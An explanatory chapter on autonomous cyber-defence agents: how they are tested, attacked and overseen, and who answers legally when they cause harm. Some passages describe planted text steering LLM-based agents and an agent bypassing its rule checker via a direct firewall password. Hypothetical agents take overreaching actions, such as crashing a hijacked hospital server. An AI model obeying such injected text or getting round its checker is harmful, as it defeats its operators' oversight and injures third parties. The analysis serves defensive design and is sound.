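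CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The company's analysis traced the crash to data that used 21 input fields when the software supplied only 20. A checking program had approved the data because it also expected 21. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the last field. A check can miss a fault if it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the thing it checks. Releasing the update to a small group of machines first would probably have exposed the fault, and CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages.

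### Six requirements and an independent evaluator

Lohn and colleagues interviewed experts and gathered six requirements to test in addition to performance and functionality. Each could have its own test, and the last column gives examples.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | The system can cope with changes in threats | Replay attacks that appeared after its training ended |
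| Auditability | Logs record its decisions and the reasons for them | Have an outsider reconstruct an incident from the logs |
| Directability | Operators can redirect or stop it | Send a stop order in the middle of an action |
| Observability | Operators have enough information to follow events and judge performance | Pause an exercise and ask operators what the agent is doing |
| Security | The system resists theft, leaks and compromise | Have testers try to change its rules |
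| Transferability | Agents work in real environments that differ from their training | Add, remove and rename machines |

None of these directly covers whether an agent obeys its rules, although good logs would let an auditor check afterwards. Lohn and colleagues acknowledge that the people involved may want different things from the tests and that no set of tests can cover everything.

In Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, Frazer-Nash provided the agents and the defence company QinetiQ evaluated them. Separate evaluation matters because builders may test an agent only on the problems they had in mind when they designed it.

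In April 2025, QinetiQ described its evaluation process, which has six phases and relies on repeated cycles of evaluation and refinement. Evaluators gather evidence about whether an agent is safe and fit for purpose, and they update their estimates of the main risks as they learn more. In a demonstration, other companies trained agents to defend a simulated military communications network. QinetiQ then tested the best one in a more realistic environment. It judged agents by how well the network's users could still achieve four mission objectives, and made these comparisons:

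- the network with neither an attack nor an agent
- the network under attack
- the agent's ability to restore the network after an attack
- any harm the agent did when there was no attack
- the agent's performance across different scenarios

Testing the agent without an attack is especially useful, because a network may spend most of its time not under attack. Suppose an agent raises mission success from 50% to 80% during attacks but lowers it from 98% to 97% at other times. It improves average mission success only if the network is under attack more than 1/31 of the time, or about 12 days a year. A test that included only attacks would measure the 30-point gain but not the 1-point loss.

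QinetiQ also found differences between the ways the two environments were configured. It concluded that more varied training could make future agents more robust.

### Changed networks and unfamiliar attackers

Agents often do much worse when the network or the attacker differs from what they trained on. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Beyond CAGE* with agents they had entered in the second CAGE challenge, where a perfect score is zero. The table gives the results for their best entry, which came second in the contest. They didn't retrain it for the changed networks.

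| Change to the network | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | −57.1 |
| More routes for the attacker | −71.2 |
| Four users' computers swap identities | −166.2 |
| Two servers swap identities | −172.3 |

The agent had learned facts about individual machines, such as which decoys suited which server, and those facts were wrong after a swap. Wolk and colleagues also tried an attacker that wasted turns on machines it already controlled. Simple scripted defenders did better against it than against the usual attacker, but the best entry's losses rose by 38%.

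King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, slowed the same contest's attackers by having them skip about half their turns. In the worst case, the winning entry's score fell by 1,982%, meaning its losses were about 21 times as large. That entry chose between two specialist policies, and against one slow attacker it chose the wrong one.

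King and colleagues' own agents represent the network as a graph of machines and connections, so they don't depend on each machine's position in a list. Shuffling the list changed their scores by less than 2%, and they did about as well or better against the slow attackers. Adding eight users' computers, which nearly doubled the number of places to attack, caused them difficulty. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman, 2025) also aims for agents that can defend networks of different sizes and layouts without retraining.

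Using a graph doesn't protect an agent from a more damaging attacker. Rice and colleagues found that when the attacker concentrated on disruption, average losses rose from 187 to 1,116 points for KEEP, which uses a graph, and from 136 to 843 for H-MARL. *Trident* (2026) used a small trained language model to plan attacks in the same challenge. These attacks reduced defenders' performance by 628% on average, which implies losses about seven times as large.

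These results are all scores rather than counts of broken limits. Other experiments come closer. Silva counted how often agents exceeded their budgets, Barnes counted wrong containments, and Mujtaba and colleagues measured agreement with an operator's priorities separately from the reward. A better test of premise 6 would change the network or the attacker, then count both the forbidden actions an agent proposes and those that take effect. If forbidden proposals rose from one in 1,000 to one in 10, a separate rule checker might still block them all, but the company would then be relying almost entirely on the checker.

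### Attacks on the controls

An attacker may find it easier to corrupt an agent's rules or information than to evade the agent. Someone who can edit the rule store could forbid the agent from isolating a compromised machine, or permit it to delete backups. An attacker who alters the logs can hide a breach, and if engineers retrain the agent on those logs, the false entries could teach it to ignore an attack.

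The agent's inputs are harder to protect because attackers write some of them, such as phishing emails and the names of malicious files. In Barnes's experiment, planted text that fit the incident influenced the models' actions in 15–25% of runs. Crude orders to ignore instructions worked in at most 10% of runs.

Where an agent runs also affects its security. Lohn and colleagues point out that attackers could probably steal and study an agent that runs on the machines it defends, which would let them practise against a copy. An agent in a separate data centre is easier to protect, but it depends on communications that an attacker might interfere with.

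A company can keep the rules under an account that the agent can't use, require two people to approve changes, and copy the logs immediately to a separate system. It should then test these protections, for instance by having testers try to change a rule from an ordinary administrator's account and recording how long it takes anyone to notice.

### Managing the risk from the defence itself

Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2022), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk*, consider harm from the defence itself as well as from attacks. An agent might shut down a service needlessly or create a new weakness. While fighting an attack on an oil refinery, it might disable control systems and cause an explosion. It could also protect some people at the expense of others.

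They doubt that a person can help once a fast response has begun. They compare it to a self-driving car that starts to swerve around a child, where a driver who grabs the wheel may ruin the manoeuvre. The comparison suits a response that takes seconds better than one that takes hours. Their proposals therefore concentrate on shaping the agent beforehand:

- **Training data:** people label examples of attacks and harmless activity that represent what the agent will meet.
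- **Feedback:** the agent's reward takes account of the harm its actions cause.
- **Constraints:** a second model learns to distinguish the agent's actions from ones that people consider acceptable, and the agent adjusts until the second model can't tell them apart.

All three need good data, and little data exists on the harm that autonomous defenders cause. The proposed constraint is also weaker than a rule. Isolating a payroll server may look much like isolating any other server, so a model that judges resemblance could miss an important difference. These methods may reduce the number of bad proposals, but a company still needs a separate checker to block the rest.

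### What a proof can establish

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Proving much about a large neural network is difficult, but a rule checker can be small enough to verify because it only compares a proposed action with a set of rules. Engineers could prove that it never allows an action that a rule denies, and that it denies any action no rule covers.

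Amazon has used this approach for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) describes how engineers wrote a model of the rule engine and proved properties of it. Because the proofs apply only to the model, the engineers also ran the model and the software that customers use on many random inputs to check that the two agreed. The proofs led them to four bugs, and the random tests and related checks found 21 more.

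A proof that the checker allows only safe actions depends on its records of the network being accurate. Suppose a rule requires at least one login server to be working, and the agent asks to isolate server A. The checker's records show that server B is working, so it allows the isolation. But B crashed four minutes ago, so now nobody can log in, even though the checker worked exactly as its designers had proved it would.

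The company can estimate how often this will happen. If it checks a sample of its records and finds that 2% are wrong, a decision that depends on five independent records has almost a 10% chance of relying on at least one wrong record. The company can reduce the risk by having the checker attempt a login on server B just before letting the agent isolate A.

A proof also can't show that the company chose the right rule, or that the agent has no way around the checker. If the agent has a password that works directly on the firewall, it can act without the checker's approval. Premise 6 is therefore most plausible for limits that the agent can't bypass and that depend on few facts about the network. A cap of 20 isolations an hour is a good example, because the checker can enforce it by counting its own approvals.

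## Accountability: who answers for a decision made in advance

An agent can keep to every limit and still do harm. In an earlier example, a food distributor's agent isolated a server at 3 a.m. on a Sunday because the backup account was copying customer records to an unfamiliar address. Suppose the alarm was false because the company's backup supplier had moved to a new data centre that night without telling anyone.

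The agent had followed every rule. The server was on the list of machines it could isolate, and the agent had estimated the probability of theft at 82%, above the required 75%. It paged the analyst on call at once. The analyst answered after 40 minutes and took two more hours to establish that the copying was harmless. Without delivery labels, the lorries left three hours late, and shops refused two loads of chilled food that had become too warm.

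To ask who should answer for the food is to ask several questions at once.

| Question | What decides it | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | Whose acts contributed to it | The supplier that moved, the people who allowed the isolation, and the agent that carried it out |
| Who is to blame? | Who did something they should have known not to do | Perhaps only the supplier |
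| Who has to explain it? | Who had authority over the agent's limits | The security manager who approved the rule |
| Who has to pay? | Contracts, insurance and the law | The distributor first, which may then claim from the supplier |

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, argued that learning machines would do some harm for which nobody could justly be responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which also underlies the tracking and tracing conditions. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

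1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.
2. Somebody has this control over an ordinary machine. The manual describes how it behaves, so the operator answers for harm if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
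4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
5. Therefore, nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody could have predicted the delay. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, and so has to deal with the gap in responsibility.

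Premise 4 fits defensive agents well, since an agent may isolate a machine in two seconds. Premise 3 fits only some of them. Many agents finish learning before release, so testers can run the same agent thousands of times and find out roughly how it behaves. Matthias would reply that control shrinks gradually, because even when a neural network has finished learning, people can only infer what it has learned from how it responds to tests. A playbook learns nothing, so under his argument there would be no gap if a playbook had isolated the distributor's server, even though the shops would have refused the same food.

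Matthias also chose to treat moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. His own example shows that people can settle who pays for an accident even when they can't find anyone to blame. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents.

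### Answering for foreseeable results

The usual reply to Matthias is that whoever sets a machine's limits answers for the results they could foresee. The distributor's security manager could have predicted that the agent would isolate some healthy servers, though not that it would isolate this one on this Sunday. Even if the agent's probabilities are accurate, 18% of the isolations it makes at 82% confidence will be mistakes.

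Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He says that a statistic about how well lifts perform doesn't guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible for one. A statistic can't identify the next mistake, but a known error rate makes mistakes foreseeable, and in this case somebody decided that the rate was acceptable. He also grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, though he regards this as separate from responsibility for what a particular lift does.

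On Matthias's view, nobody at the company is responsible for the isolation if the distributor's agent was still learning. On the other view, the security manager is answerable for it, but she isn't to blame if she compared the costs, consulted the depot manager and reasonably decided that the risk was worth taking. She still owes the company an explanation, and the company may owe the shops compensation. She would also deserve blame if the agent had wrongly isolated the same server twice in the previous month and she had left the rule alone.

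The reply therefore works better for explanation and payment than for blame. When everyone has taken reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame, but this isn't unique to learning machines, since a patient can also die in a well-run operation.

The case for holding the person who set the limits accountable is weaker when they lacked the information to foresee what those limits would do. Suppose the agent's vendor updated its model without telling customers, and cases that used to score 60% now scored 82%. The manager's 75% threshold would then allow isolations she never intended. The vendor should answer for those, because it knew about the change and she didn't.

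### Who could have prevented it

Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that a regulator may ask who isolated a network and find that no person did so at the time. They conclude that responsibility is spread across designers, deployers, vendors and operators. That is probably true, but each can then blame the others unless the company has decided beforehand who is responsible for what.

Kang and colleagues propose a record that lists the role, authority and duties of each organisation or person involved, and the evidence each must keep. Their example puts the company and its shift supervisor in a single row, with writing the agent's limits among their duties. The table below adapts this example but splits that row into three, because the person on duty may have had no part in writing the limits.

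| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying organisation | Decide what the agent may do; suspend its powers | Approve the operating domain; rehearse override and rollback | Each version of the domain; records of rehearsals |
| Author of the rules | Draft and revise rules | Turn the approved policy into rules that work | Each version of a rule, with reasons |
| Shift supervisor | Reduce the agent's authority or halt it | Review high-impact actions; respond to alerts | Times of acknowledgements, overrides and halts |
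| Vendor | Issue urgent updates; withdraw faulty playbooks | Test the agent; disclose its known limits; deliver updates on time | Model versions; test reports |
| Outside security provider | Hold actions that await approval; report incidents | Monitor as the contract requires; preserve data; help investigators | Escalation log; record of performance against the contract |

A person's duty needs to match their authority. The distributor's shift supervisor can halt the agent but can't change the 75% threshold, so she should answer for her response to the alert, not for the threshold. In practice, blame often falls on whoever was working most closely with the machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

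The engineer who writes the rules may only be encoding a manager's decision. If the manager chose a threshold of 75%, the manager answers for that choice, and the engineer answers for any mistake in encoding it, such as typing 57%. If the threshold came with the product and nobody at the company reviewed it, the company still answers for switching the agent on, and the vendor should have to explain why it thought 75% was a sensible default.

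An outside provider's duties depend on its contract. Suppose the analyst who took 40 minutes to answer worked for a provider that had promised a reply within an hour. The provider would have met its contract, and the distributor would have to explain why it bought a one-hour service for a depot whose lorries leave two hours after the alarm.

### Seven conditions for due care

Kang and colleagues also list seven conditions for showing that a company took due care. They call the list a "Mitigation Safe Harbor", after similar arrangements for self-driving cars, but say that meeting the conditions does not automatically give legal immunity.

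1. The company has declared the agent's operating domain and forbidden actions, and keeps each version.
2. People have authorised high-impact actions in advance and can review them within a time limit.
3. Independent testers have attacked the agent and run it in shadow mode within its declared domain.
4. Logs record its decisions in a way that reveals tampering.
5. The company installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
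6. Operators have more than one way to override the agent, and regularly rehearse override and rollback.
7. The company reports incidents to the appropriate registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

A deployment qualifies only if it meets all seven requirements, but not every agent has to qualify. An agent that only advises is exempt. An agent that takes reversible actions needs a risk assessment and controls for override, logging, rollback and updates. An agent that takes high-impact actions must meet all seven requirements and also needs formal authorisation and some way to pay for damage.

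The condition about updates could cause trouble because installing an update everywhere at once can be dangerous, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. The vendor's deadline therefore has to leave time for a staged release. The conditions also do little to ensure that the declared domain is sensible. A company could declare that its agent may do nearly anything, have it tested within those limits and keep thorough records of the result.

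### The accountability score

Kang and colleagues combine their evidence into a score for a single action:

*L* = *α* × *outside* + *β* × (1 − *P*) + *γ* × *breach*

Here *outside* is 1 if the action was outside the operating domain and 0 otherwise. *P* is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the agent in time, and *breach* is 1 if the company materially failed any of the seven conditions. Policymakers choose the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. A higher score means the deploying company is more accountable.

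Suppose every weight is 1. An action outside the domain, with an override probability of 0.2 and no breach of due care, scores

1 + (1 − 0.2) + 0 = 1.8.

The highest possible score with these weights is 3. If the distributor's analysts had a 0.6 chance of overriding the agent in time on a Sunday night, the agent's mistaken isolation scores only 0.4, because the action was inside the domain and the company had met the conditions.

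Kang and colleagues call the score "a measurement model, not a damages function", and the formula has no term for the amount of harm. An agent that isolated an unused laptop outside its domain could score 1.8 without inconveniencing anyone, while the isolation that spoiled two loads of food scores 0.4. The score also covers only the deploying company, so it can't be used to divide a bill between the company, the vendor and the backup supplier. Its purpose is to organise an investigation, as each term corresponds to particular evidence: the declared domain, the records of how quickly staff respond, and the proof of due care.

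Even for that purpose, the score should be interpreted carefully. It adds almost a full point for any action too fast to override, including one that the company had good reason to automate and could undo in seconds. The breach term is the same for one late update as for failing all seven conditions. A company can also lower its score by declaring a wider domain, which would reward the carelessness that the score is meant to expose.

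The terms can also overlap. In Scenario B, where an agent locked out a whole company after a clock fault, Kang and colleagues count the first two terms, because the agent acted outside its domain and alerted people too late. With weights of 1 and no chance of a timely override, the score is 2. But late review also appears to breach the second due-care condition, which would make the score 3. Anyone using the score to compare companies would first have to decide whether one failure can count twice.

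### What a log must contain

Investigators can establish who answers for a decision only if they can reconstruct it. Kang and colleagues want logs to include the alerts, the context, the versions of the model and policy, the confidence scores, the actions considered, the commands sent and any overrides. The log also needs to identify the version of each rule and threshold and who approved it. The distributor's log might contain the following:

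| Part of the log | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 03:00:04, backup account sends customer records to an unknown address | Whether there was good evidence of an attack |
| Context | Calendar of planned changes, read at 02:58, has no entry for tonight | Whether anyone had warned of the move |
| Versions | Model 4.2; server rule, version 6; 75% threshold, version 3 | Which limits applied at that moment |
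| Approval | Security manager approved the rule and threshold on 12 March, after replaying last year's alerts | Who chose the limits, and on what basis |
| Judgement | 82%; options were to isolate the server, block the address or ask | Whether a milder response was available |
| Action | Isolation ordered at 03:00:09 and complete at 03:00:11 | Whether the command took effect |
| People | Analyst paged at 03:00:12, answered at 03:40, reconnected the server at 05:40 | How much of the delay was human |

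Here the log shows that the agent could have blocked the single address and left the server running. Isolating the server broke no rule, but the manager has to explain why the rules didn't require the milder response first.

Records should show which version of the limits was in force at the time, because people change limits after accidents. If the manager raised the threshold to 90% on Monday, an investigator who tested the agent on Wednesday would find that it left the server alone, even if it had acted on the server under the old threshold. The record of approval should also include what the manager saw before approving, because a name and date show who had authority but not whether that person understood what the agent might do.

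An agent built on a language model needs a fuller record. The same model can give different answers to the same input, and a vendor may withdraw a model before the investigation begins, so investigators may not be able to reproduce a decision by running the model again. The log should hold the instructions, the data the model received and its exact output. Kang and colleagues propose giving every model, prompt, plug-in and playbook an identifier, so that investigators can trace a bad decision to the component that influenced it.

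The agent must not be able to alter the log. One common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain from that point on. Somebody who controls the entire log could recompute every code, so the company should regularly copy the latest code to a separate system. For high-impact agents, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way channel that carries data out to the log's store.

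They measure completeness as the share of required records available after an incident, and suggest 95% as a default pass mark. That could hide a serious omission. If an investigation needs 40 records, a company passes with two missing, even if those are the version of the rule and the name of its approver. Making a few records compulsory and applying the percentage to the rest would be better. Yazdinejad and colleagues add that outsiders must be able to verify the record, because a log that only the company's engineers can interpret is of little use to a regulator or a customer.

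### The EU's AI Act

Lawmakers didn't have defensive agents in mind when they wrote the main EU and Korean laws, and these laws apply to such agents unevenly. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the makers of these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse what the system does, and bring it to a safe stop.

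Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and oversight should match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Limits set in advance could therefore be part of an acceptable design if people can also intervene while the system runs.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed uses, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports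 that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

Most companies' defensive agents will probably not be high-risk even after those dates. AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component, and under recital 55 of the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) reports that the Commission took the same view in its draft guidelines of May 2026. It adds that the critical infrastructure category covers only organisations that governments have designated as critical entities, in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The food distributor is therefore outside it.

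Under the draft guidelines, a power company's AI isn't high-risk if it monitors the cybersecurity of the grid's networks, but it is if it looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor power loads, stability or shutdown procedures. An agent that reads the same data for both purposes may not qualify for the exemption, because it isn't used solely for cybersecurity.

AI in regulated products is a separate category with no such clear exemption. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports that, under the draft guidance, AI used for cybersecurity may be within scope if its failure could endanger people or property. The amended Act counts AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent built into a hospital scanner that can disconnect the scanner during a procedure might qualify if the scanner needs a third-party safety assessment.

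Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that an earlier Commission document went further, treating AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices as high-risk. The July amendment probably narrows this, because it excludes products that need a third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety.

One duty in the Act already applies to ordinary agents. Companies that provide or use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, though under wording in force since July they needn't guarantee any particular level. The distributor would have to help its analysts understand a trained agent or one built on a language model. A fixed playbook would generally fall outside the Act, because people wrote all its rules.

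### Security duties under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on network security, is more likely to apply to the distributor, and it covers playbooks as much as AI. It applies to medium-sized and large organisations in many sectors, including food wholesaling, and to providers of outside security services. Under Article 20, an organisation's management body must approve its measures for managing cybersecurity risk, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. National law must allow managers to be held liable if the organisation breaches its security duties.

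The directors needn't approve every threshold. But letting software shut down servers without human approval is a significant security measure, and directors who had never heard of it would struggle to show that they were overseeing it. One mistaken isolation wouldn't by itself prove a breach of duty, because the duty is to take appropriate and proportionate measures, and such measures can still fail.

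NIS2 also requires organisations to report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Any event that compromises the availability of data or services can count as an incident, even if no attacker was involved, so an agent that wrongly took down a company's main systems could create a duty to report. Three hours of late lorries might not be serious enough to report. NIS2 is a directive, so the details depend on each country's law.

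### Who pays under product liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member countries to put it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it too hard to prove.

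The directive also rejects Matthias's conclusion with respect to compensation. Its recitals say that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

It would still not help the distributor or the shops, because only individuals can claim. They can do so for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for business, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. A patient injured because a defective agent disconnected a ward system could claim against the vendor. The case would be harder if the agent had worked as designed and the hospital had written a bad rule, because the patient would then have to claim against the hospital under other law.

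Contracts mostly determine which company bears a loss, and they often cap what a software vendor has to pay. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the July 2024 outage, which Delta said cost it about $500 million. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, to which such caps don't always apply. The distributor should read the liability clauses in its contracts with the vendor and the backup supplier before it switches the agent on, and ask its insurer whether the policy covers an outage caused by the distributor's own defences.

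### Korea's AI Framework Act

South Korea's AI Framework Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires businesses that supply "high-impact" AI to manage risks, provide for human supervision and document the measures they take. High-impact AI can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as energy, drinking water and healthcare. An agent that protects an ordinary office network probably isn't high-impact, but one that can disconnect equipment at a water plant might be. Even then, many of the duties would fall on the vendor, because a company that only uses a bought agent on its own network is likely to count as a user rather than a supplier.

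Kang and colleagues, two of whom work at South Korea's National Security Research Institute, find that the Act and the country's official AI security guidance offer principles but don't specify operating domains, control states or records of each action. They suggest that an expert body draw up a standard profile for defensive agents, with a common format for evidence, and that companies then classify their agents' actions and rehearse overrides. They describe this as an operational plan, not an interpretation of the law. A Korean company that followed it would therefore have better records but no assurance that a court would accept them as proof of due care.

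## Defensive action outside the defender's own network

An agent that isolates the wrong server on its owner's network mostly harms the owner and the owner's customers. Some agents could also act on other people's machines, for instance by disabling the server an attack comes from. The agent's owner then knows less about the target and has fewer ways to undo a mistake. If the owner is a government, it also has obligations to other states.

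### Four degrees of action

| Degree | Example | What the agent needs to know | Who suffers from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence inside one's own systems | Isolate an infected laptop | Whether the laptop is infected | The owner, its staff and customers |
| Blocking at the boundary | Refuse traffic from an outside address | Whether the traffic is malicious | The owner, and outsiders who can no longer get through |
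| Disrupting an attacker's server | Crash the machine that sends orders to the malware | Also what the server is, where it is and who else relies on it | Anyone who uses the server |
| Striking back | Wipe the attacker's own computers | Also who ordered the attack and how they will respond | A person, company or country that may have done nothing |

The biggest legal change is between blocking traffic and disrupting the server that sends it. Blocking alters only the defender's equipment, even if the traffic comes from abroad. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a study for the Australian Army, Haataja (2024) concludes that states may lawfully let software block traffic by itself. Disrupting a server usually means breaking into it or overloading it, which is generally a crime for a private company, whatever the attacker did first. The company can instead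 ask the hosting provider, which at least knows who its customer is, to shut the server down.

Tracing an attack falls between the two. A state's agent might enter a server just to identify who is using it. Haataja thinks few states would currently call this a violation of sovereignty, because states tend to treat it as espionage.

### Why rules are harder to write further out

A company can keep a list of its own machines and what they do, but it has no such list for other people's machines. Attackers often work through computers they have broken into, so the server used to control an attack may belong to a dentist or a university. Attackers can also plant clues that point to another group or country.

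AI agents may make attackers even harder to identify. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million accounts. The paper argues that identity and accountability become much harder to trace when so few people act through so many agents. Investigators of an attack by AI agents could face the same difficulty.

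Uncertainty also accumulates. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that an attack is real. If the attack is real, the agent is 90% sure that it has found the server behind it. If it has found the right server, it is 80% sure that nobody else relies on that server. The chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%. A threshold that required only 90% confidence that the attack is real would let the agent go ahead.

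The formula for isolating a machine also includes the harm the action would do. A finance department can estimate this for its own payments server, but the harm from acting on a stranger's server could range from nothing to the failure of a city's ambulance dispatch. Rollback is also harder, because the agent has no backup of the stranger's server and may lose access if it crashes.

Haataja concludes that states can control a planned attack in advance more easily than an automatic counter-attack. His example is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that the United States and Israel reportedly built to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant without anyone directing it at the time. Its designers knew exactly which equipment they were targeting, so although it spread to computers in other countries, it did no damage there. A defensive agent can't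 choose who attacks it, and its rules have to cover servers that nobody has studied.

A government could narrow this gap by letting its agent disrupt only servers that analysts had already examined. The agent could not then disrupt a server the attacker had just rented, and it would often face such servers.

### What international law requires

States agree that international law applies to their cyber operations but disagree about where several of its limits lie. Five parts of this law matter most here.

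**Sovereignty** is a state's authority over its territory, including the computers there. France's and Iran's positions suggest that any unauthorised entry into their systems violates it. New Zealand thinks some intrusions don't, and Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break.

**Non-intervention** forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide, such as its political system or foreign policy. Breaching this rule requires intent, unlike breaching sovereignty.

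**The ban on force** comes from the UN Charter. Many states decide whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional use of force. An operation that destroys equipment or injures people would probably count, even if nobody intended the harm.

**Countermeasures** are otherwise unlawful acts by which a state tries to make another state stop wronging it. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. Countermeasures can't involve force, must be proportionate to the injury, should be reversible as far as possible and must end once the other state complies. The injured state must first call on the other to stop and, except in urgent cases, give notice of what it will do.

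A government may take countermeasures only against a state that is responsible for a wrong. If a criminal gang rents a server in Portugal, that alone doesn't entitle the victim's government to take countermeasures against Portugal. A government that blames the wrong state acts at its own risk, so an honest mistake by its agent would not excuse it.

**Self-defence** permits force only against an armed attack, and only if the force is necessary and proportionate. Most states think an armed attack must be graver than other uses of force, while the United States sets the same threshold for both. Australia and some other states would also let a state act before the attack occurs, if it would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively.

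| Condition | What people can write as a rule | What needs judgement at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Respect sovereignty | Alter no machine unless it is known to be in the home country | Whether the location is right |
| Don't coerce another state | The purpose of the system, which people choose beforehand | Little, unless somebody changes the purpose |
| Don't use force | Never touch equipment that controls physical processes | What else depends on the server |
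| Countermeasures: a state is responsible for a wrong | The minimum evidence required | Who ordered the attack |
| Countermeasures: proportionate and temporary | Time limits, caps and automatic expiry | How serious the injury is |
| Self-defence: there is an armed attack | A level of death or destruction that would count | What caused the damage, and in what circumstances |
| Self-defence: force is necessary | Try blocking first | Whether diplomacy or other peaceful means would work |

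Haataja tests these conditions on an imaginary agent called Chaos, which protects state A's government systems and critical infrastructure. When blocking fails to stop an attack from state B, Chaos traces the source and disrupts it. To use force lawfully in self-defence, Chaos would have to attribute the attack to state B, recognise it as an armed attack and keep its response necessary and proportionate. Haataja thinks programmers could encode some of these assessments but not the political and strategic parts. He accepts that the response could be lawful if Chaos could make them all, so on his reading the law doesn't require a human decision each time.

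Leaders can settle some political questions before an attack. A cabinet could decide in advance, for example, how much destruction it would treat as an armed attack. But it couldn't know in advance that state B's government would phone that night to say that one of its own systems had malfunctioned and that it was shutting the system down. The need to take account of such facts is a better reason to keep a person involved than the political nature of the decision.

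Acting before an attack is harder to justify. In another version of the case, Chaos finds dormant malware from state B that could open the floodgates of a dam. Chaos can delete the malware from state A's computers, so it is difficult to argue that Chaos needs to use force against state B.

### Tools that may behave unpredictably

Haataja regards autonomous software as a tool, regardless of how it works internally. People write it, choose its goal and decide to switch it on, so they have to make sure its use is lawful. He describes autonomy as a form of control that people exercise before the software runs. A state can be responsible even when no individual is to blame, so the responsibility gap that Matthias described matters less between states than within a company.

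Holding a state responsible for a tool doesn't make the tool predictable, however. Haataja also imagines a version of Stuxnet that learns for itself how to disrupt Natanz, and he accepts that it would be more likely to have effects its developers didn't expect. If this malware caused serious damage in a third country, the state that released it would have broken the law just as if the state had planned the damage.

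The doubts are strongest for agents that act on the open internet during a war. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. Soldiers and civilians often rely on the same cables and data centres. An agent can measure how much traffic a server carries, but the amount is a poor guide to whether the traffic includes emergency calls.

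The two positions are compatible because calling an agent a tool determines who is responsible for it, while its unpredictability is a reason not to use it where a mistake could harm third parties. Haataja suggests restricting where such software can spread and having it erase itself after a set time. These measures limit how much an agent can do, but it can still disable the wrong server in its first minute.

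### A control server on a hospital's network

Suppose malware has infected 300 computers at a government ministry, and they all receive commands from one address abroad. The ministry's agent is allowed to disable any server if it is at least 95% confident that the server controls malware on government machines. It is 97% confident about the server at this address, so it breaks in and crashes the server.

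The agent correctly identified the control server. But the server was a hospital computer that the attackers had taken over, and it carried test results from the laboratory to the wards. Doctors now have to wait for results by telephone, and a patient's treatment is delayed.

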